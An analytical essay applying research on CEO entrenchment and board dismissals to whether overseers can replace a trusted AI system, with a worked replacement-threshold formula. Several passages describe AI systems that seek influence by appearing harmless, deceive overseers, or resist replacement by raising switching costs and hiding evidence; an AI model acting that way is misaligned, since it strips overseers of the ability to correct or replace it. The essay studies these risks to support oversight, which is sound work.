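# What CEO entrenchment implies about replacing a trusted, high-performing AI system

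## Boards, overseers and the power to replace

CEO entrenchment occurs when a chief executive officer (CEO) stays in the job although the company's shareholders would be better off with someone else. In principle, the board of directors can prevent this. Shareholders elect the board, which hires the CEO, sets the CEO's pay, reviews the results and can dismiss the CEO, usually by a simple vote. But research finds that boards seldom dismiss CEOs, and that a run of success gives a CEO leverage over the directors. Some of the worry about advanced AI is similar. The people in charge of an AI system may keep the legal and technical right to remove it, but find after some years of good service that removing it would do too much harm, or that they can't bring themselves to do it. The question is whether evidence from companies supports that worry.

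Here, the incumbent is the CEO or AI system now in place, the successor is the person or system that would take over, and the overseers are those entitled to replace the incumbent.

### Principals and agents

Economists treat the relation between a board and a CEO as a principal-agent problem. The classic statement is a 1976 paper by Michael Jensen and William Meckling. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes it, an agency relationship is a contract in which one party (the principal) engages another (the agent) to perform a service and lets the agent make some decisions on its behalf. Whenever the agent's interests or information differ from the principal's, there are agency costs: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the value lost because the agent's decisions still diverge from the principal's wishes. The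 CEO is the board's agent, and the directors are the shareholders' agents, so a board's failure to dismiss a bad CEO may itself be an agency cost to shareholders.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a paper about AI agents that outlive their owners, says a principal can respond to an agent's drift with monitoring, incentives and, as a last resort, dismissal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes the view, which others dispute, that an artificial agent has no interests of its own. If so, incentive pay would not work on an AI system. The system could still diverge from what its principal wants, because nobody can specify an objective completely. For example, an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. In *Governing AI Agents*, a law review article, Kolt (2026) doubts that monitoring will suffice for agents that make uninterpretable decisions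 at great speed and scale. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) adds that even a principal who could observe an agent's internal states might still misjudge its intent.

If that is right, the power to dismiss matters more for an AI system than it does in a company. But developers can also retrain the incumbent system, which a board cannot do with a CEO.

### Formal and practical power

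Suppose the board of a chain of hardware stores can dismiss its CEO at any meeting by majority vote. She has doubled sales in six years, but two directors now suspect that she overstates the inventory. They estimate that keeping her would lead to an expected loss of $10 million that a successor would avoid. Changing CEOs would cost the company $4 million in severance, search fees and lost orders. Replacing her would leave shareholders $6 million better off, so the board should do it. But the board never votes, because she recruited most of the directors, they praised her to the press in March, and nobody wants to be the one who raises it.

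That board still has the formal power to replace her, meaning the legal or technical right to do it. But it lacks practical power, meaning the ability to use that right with consequences the overseers will accept.

Two things discourage the board in the example from replacing the CEO. The $4 million is a switching cost, a real cost to the company of moving from the incumbent to a successor. The embarrassment is overseer reluctance, which affects the directors but not the shareholders. Whether she is entrenched depends on which of the two keeps her in place. If the switching cost were $15 million, shareholders would lose by the change, so the board would be right to keep her and she would not be entrenched, even though the board would be no freer to dismiss her than before. A CEO who stays for twenty years because no available candidate would do better isn't entrenched either.

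From the outside, all these cases look the same, with long service, good results and no dismissal. That boards seldom dismiss CEOs therefore proves little until someone estimates what a successor would have achieved. A third possible explanation is that CEOs behave well because the board could dismiss them.

Writers on AI have described the gap between the two kinds of power, though not by these names. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contains a scenario in which companies and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI because they can't otherwise keep pace, and people lose the skills they would need to take command again. It compares this dependence to that on power grids, which a society can shut off only at immense expense. The off switch remains, but "the cost of pressing the off switch grows more and more prohibitive". This forecast rests on analogy rather than measurements, and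 the cost it describes is nearly all switching cost. A society in that position would be right to keep a system that worked well, but it would be in trouble if the system stopped working well or never had.

### Who oversees an AI system

A CEO has one board. An AI system usually has several overseers, each able to withdraw something different.

The developer, which trained the model, can retire it (withdraw it from use) with or without keeping the weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model. If the developer has published the weights, retirement doesn't affect the copies other people hold. A customer, such as a firm, hospital or ministry, can withdraw its own tasks, data, money and permissions, but this doesn't stop the model from running for everyone else. A regulator can withdraw legal permission to sell or use the system in its territory, to the extent the law allows.

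It follows that "we can replace it" may be true for one overseer and false for another on the same day. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make the general point. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they hold that it always depends on who is in control and at what level. A hospital that can no longer run its wards without a particular model has lost something important, while the developer could retire the same model next week. (The hospital might well regard that as the bigger danger.)

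Overseers with the formal power to shut down an AI system may also find that power hard to use. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, describes what it would have taken to shut down GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. OpenAI would have had to turn off ChatGPT and several separate interfaces for programmers, spread over data centres around the world, and Microsoft was running GPT-4 services of its own. The essay also recalls that Microsoft turned off its chatbot Tay 16 hours after releasing it in 2016, then accidentally turned it back on a week later. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out a further difficulty with automatic kill switches. Somebody has to specify the triggering events in advance, and an agent working on its own in unfamiliar situations will often meet events that nobody foresaw.

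*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) cites company law scholarship on boards that delegate decisions to AI, which holds that directors must keep some discretion to overrule the AI to carry out their duties to the company. Yet the paper also suggests that once an autonomous tool outperforms human specialists, directors could probably fulfil those duties without having people check its work. Directors in that position would still have the discretion to overrule the AI, but little basis for using it.

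### What "replacing the AI" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different changes, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

The most common kind of replacement is a change of model version. The developer replaces an older model with a newer one, often on its own schedule, and customers adapt. Retraining also counts, since it produces a new version. The successor comes from the same company and probably from similar methods, so it may share any problems those methods caused.

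Changing suppliers is the customer's decision. The customer moves the work to a competitor's model and has to redo whatever it had fitted to the old one, including instructions, tests, connections to other software and staff habits. This resolves distrust of the developer, but a customer that distrusts AI systems in general would have to return the work to people or to simpler software. That requires having people who still know how to do the work, and *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that this capacity will erode.

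The ways of replacing an AI system have rough counterparts in companies. A new version from the same developer resembles promoting a deputy whom the outgoing CEO trained, and a new supplier resembles an outside hire. Returning the work to people would be like abolishing the post of CEO and sharing out the duties, but boards that dismiss a CEO almost always appoint another. Evidence from companies is therefore of some use for understanding a swap from one model to another, but of hardly any use for understanding a return to working without AI.

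### How agency research entered the debate on AI

The exchange that brought principal-agent theory into arguments about AI risk began with *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He proposed a more gradual scenario to replace the picture of a sudden machine takeover. In its first half, machine learning makes people much better at pursuing goals they can measure and only a little better at pursuing those they can't. Institutions come to pursue measurable proxies for their goals. Police forces, for example, reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them. People grow richer for a while, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

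In the second half, training also produces some systems that seek influence. These would score well, because good performance is a good way to gain influence. If overseers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy. Early on, such systems would gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. Overseers would then learn rather little from a long record of good service, since both honest and influence-seeking systems would have one. Near the end, leaders may find that "despite their nominal authority they don't actually have control".

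This is a gap between formal and practical power, but it differs slightly from the one in the hardware company. The directors never give their order, whereas Christiano's generals give one that is ignored.

The economist Robin Hanson replied within weeks in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). His argument concerns agency rents, the extra gains an agent can extract because the principal and rival agents can't see everything it knows and does. He finds it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in step with the value of the activity, so someone who does twice as much through agents loses about twice as much to them and still comes out ahead. As he reads Christiano, the argument needs losses to grow so much faster that people end up worse off in absolute terms, and Hanson knew of no support for that in a large academic literature. That research had identified many things that make agents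 harder to manage, such as hidden information and noisy results, but had not found that smarter agents are worse, other things equal. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest rents. Hanson asks the reader to picture a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom, and doubts that the child does worse as the candidates become more capable.

Hanson's list of aggravating factors deserves more attention than the monarch example. It includes agents being "more unique" and agents finding it easier to coordinate. Both make replacement harder, because an agent with no near equivalent is hard to dismiss, and so is one whose possible successors would side with it. His general reassurance about capable agents assumes that other things stay equal, and these two factors might not.

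For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) asked Christiano whether his scenario implied enormous rents. He said it didn't. On his view, ordinary rents would be enough for AI systems to gradually accumulate influence, and people would lose their share of it even while growing richer. The literature is consistent with AI agents earning some rents but doesn't cover what they would later do with them. It also doesn't help much with sudden accidents, because most models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, whereas the accident scenarios start from an action that nobody thought of. After an extensive search that included asking several contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. They concluded that the existing models are too sensitive to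 their assumptions to transfer, though new ones might be useful.

Hanson objected in the comments that they had described him as claiming strong evidence against high rents, when he had only said that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is radically different from the cases already studied. He also called their complaint about limited models generic, since a critic could bring it against any theory. That seems fair, but the literature still contains almost nothing on principals less capable than their agents.

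Principal-agent models assume that somebody can enforce the contract. In their review, Carlier and Davidson thought this assumption reasonable wherever people use AI, because if contracts with AI systems proved unenforceable, people would promptly notice and stop using them. Their argument takes for granted that people would have the practical power to replace the systems. A reader objected that people might notice, find the losses small beside the benefits, and carry on. Neither side offered evidence, and principal-agent models couldn't supply any. The record of what boards do when they doubt a profitable CEO might provide some, since boards are overseers with an actual right to dismiss.

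Others have drawn similar analogies to companies. O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* observes that executives and boards nominally control corporations but often fail to restrain them, because their own pay depends on the corporation's objective. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* cites researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult as CEO. Her analogy is about choosing an agent and doesn't address the difficulty of removing one.

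*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* is the closest source. It was written soon after OpenAI's board dismissed its CEO, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, and it treats the episode as a preview of trying to shut down an AI. It argues that a shutdown harms particular people, who will complain, while its benefits are spread thinly over everyone. At OpenAI, senior staff stood to lose large payouts from a pending share sale. A commenter drew the opposite lesson, that the board had support until it became clear that it could give no good reason, so a shutdown with a good reason would hold. One case can't settle which view is right, but it does show that a board can use its formal power to dismiss a CEO and still fail to keep him out.

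Even this essay concerns an emergency stop for an AI that has visibly misbehaved. None of these works fully states the argument from CEOs, which is that because boards seldom remove successful CEOs, we should expect the overseers of a trusted, high-performing AI system to lose the practical power to replace it. Anyone who wants to test that argument first has to piece it together from economists' model of board and CEO as bargaining parties, measured dismissal rates, and the cases in which somebody has tried to replace an AI model.

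## The argument from CEOs to AI systems

The argument has four steps:

1. As a CEO proves able, the board loses leverage over them.
2. Boards then keep some CEOs whom shareholders would be better off replacing.
3. The causes of this also apply to people who oversee a trusted AI system.
4. So those overseers will lose the practical power to replace it.

Research on companies bears directly only on steps 1 and 2. Step 3 extends the argument from companies to AI, so someone could accept every finding about CEOs and still reject it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns in general terms that evidence for one step in a scenario doesn't automatically support the others.

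Step 4 also goes further than the earlier steps support. If boards keep some CEOs they should replace, then by analogy overseers will keep some AI systems they should replace. They would lose the power to replace AI systems altogether only if something were worse in the AI case than in companies. The weaker conclusion could still be serious if one of the systems they keep is dangerous.

### How a good record weakens a board

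The usual explanation for step 1 comes from a model by Hermalin and Weisbach (1998). In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, they asked how boards can monitor CEOs effectively when the CEOs help choose the directors. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) explains the model in plainer words.

At the start, the board doesn't know how able its CEO is. It sees the first period's profits, which depend partly on ability and partly on luck, and revises its estimate. Suppose a typical candidate for the job would make the company $10 million a year, and the CEO makes $30 million in her first year. If ability and luck account equally for the differences between CEOs' results, the board's best estimate of what she will make in a normal year is $20 million, halfway between the two.

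The board can now dismiss the CEO and hire someone from the pool of candidates, or keep her and bargain over her salary and who will fill vacancies on the board. She wants directors who are close to her, because the harder the directors look into her ability, the more likely she is to lose a job she enjoys in ways that pay can't make up for.

The directors would rather stay independent, but they concede some independence more readily than they concede higher pay. A board thinks its present degree of independence is about right, so a small reduction does the directors little harm. If the harm grows with the square of the reduction, a reduction one-tenth as large does only one-hundredth of the harm. Each extra dollar of salary, by contrast, costs the company a full dollar, starting with the first.

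The board, with its new members, then decides whether to pay for more information about the CEO, for example by commissioning an outside review. Directors with ties to her find this harder, so they are less likely to do it. If they get the information and it disappoints them, they replace her. Otherwise, she stays based on the old estimate of her ability, and the company earns whatever her true ability produces in the second period.

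The CEO's leverage comes from how able the board thinks she is compared with possible successors. Suppose a chain of stores expects to make $50 million a year under its CEO and $48 million under the best available candidate. Losing her would reduce that by only $2 million a year, so she can't ask for much. A second chain expects to make $30 million under its CEO and $15 million under its best candidate, so its CEO has far more leverage, even though her chain makes less money. A lucky CEO has as much leverage as an able one until her luck ends, since the board can't tell them apart.

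Leverage can also shift back to the board. A CEO who does badly is easy to replace, and the arrival of a strong candidate weakens even an incumbent who has done nothing wrong. The model therefore predicts that boards will be lax with CEOs who seem hard to match, not that CEOs in general become entrenched. It also predicts that this laxness will delay boards in discovering that some of these CEOs are easier to match than they seemed.

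The model has only one round of bargaining. With more rounds, boards could plausibly become less and less independent, because each new board would think its own composition about right, and the next concession would seem as minor as the last. This is an extrapolation, and it depends on the CEO's results staying good.

A board may also check less on a successful CEO even if she hasn't bargained for less oversight. Adams and colleagues describe a later model, by Hermalin (2005), in which the right to dismiss a CEO works like a financial option, so it is worth more when the board is less certain how good the CEO is. Suppose a review would show whether the CEO is worse than a typical candidate, in which case replacing her would save $8 million. When the directors think there is a 25% chance that she is worse, the review is worth $2 million to them. After several good years they might put the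 chance at 5%, which makes the review worth $400,000. If it costs $1 million, they will pay for it early on but not after those good years.

Nobody has captured that board, and it is right to save money by no longer looking for the problem. It would be wrong to stop looking if the problem were rare and extremely expensive.

### Testing the claims about boards

To support step 1, researchers would need to find that the same boards become less independent, or monitor the CEO less, after good results, especially where an equally good replacement would be hard to find. The step would fail if boards were just as strict with successful CEOs as with new ones. It would also be weaker if CEOs got their influence mainly from something else, such as owning a large block of shares, because a good record then wouldn't be the main cause.

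Comparing companies that have friendly boards with companies that have independent ones won't show whether friendly boards affect performance, because companies choose their boards to suit their own problems, as Adams and colleagues stress. A company with twelve directors may earn less than a company with seven because it has harder problems. If it needs twelve directors to deal with them, it would do even worse with seven. In the same way, a friendly board may be the result of the company's circumstances and not the cause of its performance.

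Step 2 needs an estimate of what a successor would have achieved. Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, estimated this by modeling the board's decision, and concluded that entrenchment accounts for most of the apparent cost of replacing a CEO. The step would fail if the real costs of changing CEOs explained the low firing rate instead.

Taylor raises a subtler objection himself. Keeping a particular CEO can be bad for shareholders at the time, but a company with a friendly board may have attracted a better CEO in the first place. Adams and colleagues describe a related model by Almazan and Suarez (2003). In a simplified version, a CEO can make a burdensome effort that helps the company, but a strong board can afterwards threaten to dismiss her and so take back her reward. She foresees this and doesn't make the effort, so shareholders can be better off with a weak board.

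If that is how companies work, some entrenchment is part of a deal that shareholders would accept in advance. This defence of entrenchment seems much weaker for AI, because a developer doesn't have to promise a model job security to get it to work. Overseers who become reluctant to replace a model are therefore probably getting nothing in return.

### Whether the same causes apply to AI

Kolt quotes the law scholar Roberto Tallarita, who wrote in 2023 that the AI alignment problem is "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance". The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want. That similarity is not enough for step 3, which also requires that the particular things that weaken boards weaken the overseers of AI.

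Some of the causes of CEO entrenchment probably apply to AI systems too. Overseers of an AI system judge it by its results and compare it with the alternatives, as a board does with a CEO. They also have less reason to keep checking once their checks stop finding errors. A hospital that has reviewed ten thousand of a system's recommendations and found three errors will be tempted to review fewer. This can happen even if nobody at the hospital likes the system and the system does nothing to encourage it.

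Bargaining is harder to apply to AI systems. Hermalin and Weisbach's CEO wants to keep her job and has opinions about who should sit on the board. If an AI system has no such wishes, someone or something else would have to play her part, as companies do in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The paper describes a future in which people lose influence without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to take it, because machines outcompete people in almost every role. People might try to use the state to protect their position, but the companies that profit from replacing them would use their growing wealth to push policy and public opinion the other way.

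This resembles a CEO's influence over appointments to the board, except that the people who benefit from the incumbent do the lobbying. It is a contested forecast about AI in general. Companies that make money from AI have good reason to resist a return to human labour, but a company that uses one developer's model has no obvious reason to lobby against switching to another's.

Overseers may also learn less from an AI system's good record than a board learns from a CEO's. The board in Hermalin and Weisbach's model wants to know how able the CEO is, and profits are direct evidence of that. Overseers of a trusted, high-performing AI system already know that it's able but may be unsure whether it is trustworthy, and on Christiano's account a system that was only seeking influence would have a good record too. The hardware chain's directors have a similar problem, since doubling sales doesn't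 show that the inventory figures are honest. Research that Kolt cites found that more capable agents often score higher on their training measure while doing worse at the task their designers intended. If that happens outside the laboratory, a system's record could improve while the system gets worse at its intended task.

The difficulty of switching, on the other hand, could grow faster with AI than with a CEO. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) reports that endoscopists' rate of detecting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, fell by 21% when they had to work without an AI tool after using it for 12 weeks. The paper's estimate for pilots is rougher, because it treats every pilot who fails a task he once passed as having lost the whole skill. The paper also proposes that periodic AI failures strengthen people's skills, presumably because people then have to do the work themselves.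 If so, a very reliable system would erode the skills people need to manage without it more than a mediocre one would. The paper recommends that people do 20% of tasks without AI, which it predicts would preserve most of their ability.

These figures describe a return to human work without AI. An endoscopist who moves from one supplier's detection tool to another's may never need the skill she has lost, so the switch could stay easy even as her unaided detection rate falls.

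Sienicki and Sienicki come close to stating step 4 for AI. They point out that an organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, and still find it harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They think an organisation can avoid this by keeping fallbacks. The armies in *Superintelligence Strategy* have no workable alternative, since a modern force without AI would be outmatched. The AI there has leverage in Hermalin and Weisbach's sense, because the alternative, an army without AI, is so much worse. But if the army could choose between two equally good systems, neither would have much leverage.

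The best evidence for step 3 would come from observing overseers of AI systems. It would support the step if they checked a system less after good results, found it harder to replace the longer they had used it, or kept it when those they served would have done better with another. It would count against the step if overseers routinely replaced models they trusted and liked, but less so if they did this only when the new model was plainly better, because boards can also let a good CEO go when a star becomes available. The harder test is whether overseers will accept a somewhat worse successor because they have doubts about the incumbent.

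### When replacing the incumbent pays

A simple calculation shows how strong those doubts would have to be by giving the replacement threshold, p*, the probability at which replacing the incumbent becomes worthwhile. The numbers below are made up.

- A is the incumbent's advantage over the successor, in dollars a year.
- T is the number of years the incumbent would otherwise serve.
- C is the switching cost.
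- E is overseer reluctance, as the amount of money that would deter the overseers equally.
- L is the loss if an untrustworthy incumbent stays.

Let p be the probability that the incumbent is untrustworthy. If the overseers keep it, they expect to lose p × L. If they replace it, they give up A × T, pay C and put up with E. Replacing it therefore pays when p × L is greater than A × T + C + E, which means when p is above

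p* = (A × T + C + E) / L

Suppose the incumbent is worth $10 million a year more than the successor and would serve another two years, and an untrustworthy incumbent would cause a loss of $1 billion. The table gives the threshold for three situations. Overseer reluctance (E) isn't a cost to the people the overseers serve, so the threshold for those people leaves it out.

| Situation | A × T | C | E | Threshold for those served | Threshold for overseers |
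| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little depends on the incumbent | $20m | $30m | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Much depends on it | $20m | $180m | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Much depends on it and the overseers are reluctant | $20m | $180m | $100m | 20% | 30% |

Suppose overseers think there is a 15% chance that the incumbent AI system is untrustworthy, which makes the expected loss from keeping it $150 million. If the organisation depends little on the system, replacing it costs $50 million, and they should replace it. If the organisation depends heavily on it, replacing it costs $200 million, and they should keep it. The system isn't entrenched in the second case, because keeping it is the better choice. But the organisation now carries an expected loss of $150 million that it could have avoided for $50 million if it had depended less on the system. It might have kept the switching cost down by paying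 for a second supplier, or for staff who still did some of the work by hand.

Now suppose the overseers are reluctant too, and the chance is 25%. Replacement would cost those they serve $200 million and spare them an expected loss of $250 million, for an average gain of $50 million. The overseers don't act because replacing the incumbent feels to them like a $300 million cost. The incumbent is entrenched, as it would be at any probability between 20% and 30%.

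Practical power is a matter of degree. Overseers with a threshold of 30% can't act on a modest suspicion, but they will still act on strong evidence. In this example, they would lose the power completely only if replacing the incumbent cost more than $1 billion, because they would then keep the system even if they were certain it was untrustworthy. That would take a great deal of dependence. Step 4 is more plausible if it means that overseers lose the power to act on weak or early evidence, which may be all they have while there's still time to avoid the loss.

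The formula takes p as given, but overseers can get p wrong. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, the CEO stays because the directors never acquire the information that would have turned them against her. The hardware chain's directors already have suspicions but don't act on them. An incumbent can therefore become entrenched because the overseers' estimate of p is too low or because their threshold for acting is too high.

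The two problems also make each other worse. Suppose the overseers put the chance at 4%, below all the thresholds in the table, and could pay for an investigation that would reveal the truth. If little depends on the incumbent, the investigation is worth $38 million, because in 4% of cases they would spend $50 million to avoid losing $1 billion. Its value falls to $32 million if much depends on the incumbent, and to $28 million if the overseers are also reluctant. If replacement cost the full $1 billion, the investigation would be worth nothing, because no finding could change their decision.

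### If the successor has the same fault

So far the successor has been trustworthy. If there's a probability q that it has the same fault, replacing the incumbent still leaves an expected loss of q × L. The overseers should then replace it only when

(p − q) × L > A × T + C + E

Suppose little depends on the incumbent, so replacing it costs $50 million, and p is 12%. The overseers should replace it if the successor is trustworthy. If q is instead 8%, they should keep the incumbent, because they would spend $50 million to reduce the expected loss by $40 million.

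This matters most when the successor is a new version from the same developer. If the overseers learn that the developer's training method tends to produce models that deceive people, both p and q rise. The overseers then have much more to worry about, but perhaps no more reason to change versions. To lower q, they might have to switch suppliers or return the work to people, and either is likely to cost more than an upgrade.

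### What company research can put into the formula

The threshold can rise from 5% to 30% even if the incumbent does nothing to resist replacement. A comes from doing the work well, C from what other people have built around the incumbent or forgotten how to do, and E from the overseers' own feelings. An incumbent that wanted to stay could also raise C on purpose, as a CEO might by choosing projects that only she can run, or hide the evidence that would raise p.

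Company research is most informative about A, C and E. Hermalin and Weisbach's model concerns the board's estimate of A, and Taylor's estimate concerns C and E. To match the actual number of dismissals, the average board in Taylor's model has to behave as if replacing a CEO cost shareholders at least $200 million. He attributes most of this to entrenchment, which would make E much larger than C. For an AI system, C could easily be much larger than E, with few people feeling loyal to the system and many workflows depending on it. The CEO evidence would then be a poor guide to the size of the problem and an even poorer guide to the remedy, because a more independent overseer can reduce E but can't do much about C.

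T is easy to observe for CEOs. For an AI model, T depends largely on how often the developer releases a new version, and frequent releases keep A × T small.

The research on CEOs provides little evidence about p, q or L. The boards in it are mostly trying to find out whether a CEO is good at the job, and a mistake means some years of lower profit. They seldom weigh a small chance of an enormous loss. Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth, whereas an AI system that ran a hospital or a power grid could harm people who had no say in choosing it.

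The overseers' decision depends on how much of that harm falls on them. Suppose a customer would bear only a tenth of the $1 billion loss, and replacing the system would cost it $50 million. The customer's threshold for replacement would be 50%, while the threshold for everyone affected, taken together, would still be 5%. Keeping a system that had a 40% chance of being untrustworthy would therefore make financial sense for the customer. No study of loyalty or embarrassment among company directors would have predicted that decision.

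## How much leverage boards lose over successful CEOs

Boards of large American companies dismiss about 2% of their CEOs in a typical year. Taylor based that figure on departures between 1970 and 2006 of CEOs on *Forbes* magazine's annual pay lists. According to The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment*, he read the *Wall Street Journal*'s coverage of each departure. He counted it as a dismissal if the board called it one, if reporters wrote that the board had pushed the CEO out, or if he found no other explanation, such as illness or a new job.

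Later counts are close to his. Lyman counts 1,260 dismissals among 5,005 departures at 3,627 North American companies from 1994 to 2019 in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, a 2025 draft. That is a dismissal rate of about 3% of CEOs a year. Remesal (2018) estimates 1.2% a year in *How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?*, which covers CEOs who took office between 1993 and 2013 and counts only dismissals for poor results. About 12% of CEOs leave each year for any reason.

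The low dismissal rate doesn't prove step 2 on its own, because a board is right to keep a CEO when replacing her would cost the firm more than it would gain. If CEOs differed little in ability, the right dismissal rate would be close to zero. The right rate also depends on how quickly directors can tell a bad CEO from an unlucky one. A board that needs eight years to find out will dismiss few CEOs, even if it is quite willing to fire them.

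A low dismissal rate can also mean that the threat of dismissal works. Remesal estimates that large companies with few independent directors could cut their CEOs' incentive pay by 30% if replacing a CEO cost them as little as it costs large companies with more independent boards. The CEOs would work for less incentive pay because they would have more reason to fear for their jobs, but the dismissal rate would hardly change.

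Taylor told his interviewer that "we have no benchmark" for the 2%, and he built his model to supply one.

### What happens to a board as its CEO stays on

Step 1, that a board loses leverage as its CEO proves able, can be tested without any benchmark for dismissals. The longest record comes from Graham, Kim and Leary (2017), in *CEO Power and Board Dynamics*, who reconstructed the boards of companies on the New York and American stock exchanges from 1918 to 2011, largely by copying names out of old Moody's investment manuals. They have 87,734 company-years and more than 15,000 CEOs, so they can follow one company through several CEOs. They call a director independent if he or she has never been an officer of the company and doesn't share the CEO's surname. (The company's own lawyer or banker would therefore pass.)

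Within a given company, the independent share of the board falls by 0.14 percentage points for each year the CEO stays. Over ten years that is 1.4 points, or about one seat for every seven ten-member boards.

The average effect is tiny, but it varies with the CEO's tenure and early performance. When a company promotes an insider to CEO, the share of independent directors first rises by about 0.6 percentage points, stays roughly level for eight years, and then falls by about 0.4 points a year. It falls faster for CEOs whose companies were more profitable than their industry peers in the first three years, and hardly at all for those who started badly. Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model predicts this pattern.

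Graham and colleagues also isolated the part of a CEO's tenure that good profits could predict. Each extra year of this predicted tenure went with a 1.01-point fall in board independence, seven times the average fall, or about one seat in ten over a decade. That probably overstates the effect, because high profits go with less independent boards even among CEOs of equal tenure. When they used industry-wide profits instead, which depend more on luck than on the CEO, the relation disappeared, so boards seem able to discount luck when they can see it.

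Each extra year in the job makes a CEO 2.2 percentage points more likely to also chair the board, and so to run the meetings where directors would discuss removing her. Her pay also rises by 2.4% a year beyond what profits and company size explain.

But in American companies, the fall in board independence, the most direct measure of step 1, is too small to detect after 2002, when new laws and stock exchange rules began to require more independent directors. Graham and colleagues suspect that CEOs bargained for something else instead, since long-serving CEOs became slightly more likely to chair the board.

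A director can meet the stock exchanges' definition of independence and still owe the seat to the CEO. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, therefore counted directors who joined after the CEO took office as co-opted. They studied S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010, mostly the same years in which Graham and colleagues find little. On average, 69% of directors met the definition of independence, but 47% had joined under the current CEO.

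Coles and colleagues then counted a CEO's departure before the age of 60 as a dismissal and measured how strongly poor stock returns predicted it. The link was almost two-thirds weaker on a board where 79% of the directors had joined after the CEO, one standard deviation above the average, than on an average board. It nearly vanished when all the directors had joined after the CEO. The share of formally independent directors made no detectable difference, but independent directors who had been there before the CEO did strengthen the link.

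This is the best evidence for step 1 in recent decades, though it is less decisive than it looks. The method can use only companies where a CEO left before age 60 during the period, which reduces the sample from more than 18,000 company-years to 2,152. This excludes boards that never dismissed anyone, which might include the most captured ones. A higher co-opted share is also associated with more departures overall in the same estimates, perhaps because the share rises each year until the CEO leaves. So the finding is that departures depend less on results when more of the board is co-opted, not that co-opted boards dismiss fewer people.

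### What Taylor inferred from the missing dismissals

In Taylor's model, a board starts with a guess at its CEO's ability. Each year it revises that guess based on the company's profits relative to its industry's and an "additional signal", which covers everything else directors can observe, such as market share or a project that hasn't paid off yet. The board dismisses the CEO when the guess falls far enough below a typical candidate's ability. How far depends on what directors think a dismissal would cost.

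The real part of that cost reduces profits and so shows up in the accounts, but Taylor has to infer the reluctance. He works out how often boards would dismiss CEOs if they considered only the real cost, and then how reluctant directors would have to be to explain why they dismiss so few. Lyman, who builds on Taylor's model, separates the two in a similar way. In his version, the company pays the real cost whenever a CEO leaves, even to retire, while directors feel reluctance only when they fire someone.

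According to a Knowledge at Wharton article republished in The Fiscal Times, the real cost of dismissing a CEO is about $300 million. Boards that considered only this cost would dismiss 13% of CEOs a year. The actual rate is 2%, which implies that boards behave as if a dismissal cost $1.3 billion. The $1 billion difference reflects their reluctance to dismiss CEOs.

Those numbers are far above the $200 million that Taylor gives in the paper's abstract and in his own summary of the paper. They are still consistent with it, because he says "at least $200 million", and in both accounts reluctance makes up most of the cost. Company size may explain the difference. Remesal reports Taylor's estimate as 6% of a company's assets, which is $200 million for a company with $3.3 billion in assets and $1.3 billion for one with about $22 billion. In Lyman's sample, the median company has $2.2 billion in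 assets and the mean is $17.1 billion, so the dollar figure for a "typical" company depends heavily on whether that means the median or the mean. The percentage is more useful than either dollar figure, and $200 million is the safer of the two.

Taylor estimates that shareholder value would rise by 3%, once, if boards were not reluctant to fire CEOs, and that profitability would rise by only about 0.5%. The gains are limited because even strict boards need time to recognise a bad CEO, and they would pay the real cost of replacement more often. Boards already dismiss the worst CEOs, so most of the extra dismissals would be of CEOs who are bad but not terrible.

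Reluctance also differed greatly between companies. In the larger half of the S&P 500, Taylor found it was slightly below zero. He suggests that directors of very large companies are more in the public eye and care more about their reputations. Reluctance was lower from 1990 to 2006 than in the twenty years before.

The method's weakness is that Taylor measures reluctance as whatever the rest of the model doesn't explain. The estimate therefore includes not only friendship and embarrassment but anything else that keeps boards from dismissing CEOs and doesn't show up in profits. It also includes dismissals that newspapers mistook for retirements, and any good reason for leniency that the model omits, such as a friendly board's appeal to able candidates. That appeal could be strong, because when a dismissed CEO goes on to run another company, it is typically 90% smaller. Taylor's 3% assumes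 that boards could dismiss 13% of CEOs a year without deterring able candidates.

Remesal used his model to infer which departures followed from a poor record, rather than classifying them in advance from newspaper reports. He puts the cost of replacing a CEO at 3.4% of assets, or $64 million for the median company in his sample, which is about half of Taylor's estimate. He attributes the gap to different data and modelling, and thinks it also suggests that the newspaper method misclassifies some departures. His figure combines the real cost with the board's reluctance, so it doesn't show how much of the $64 million shareholders would want the board to ignore.

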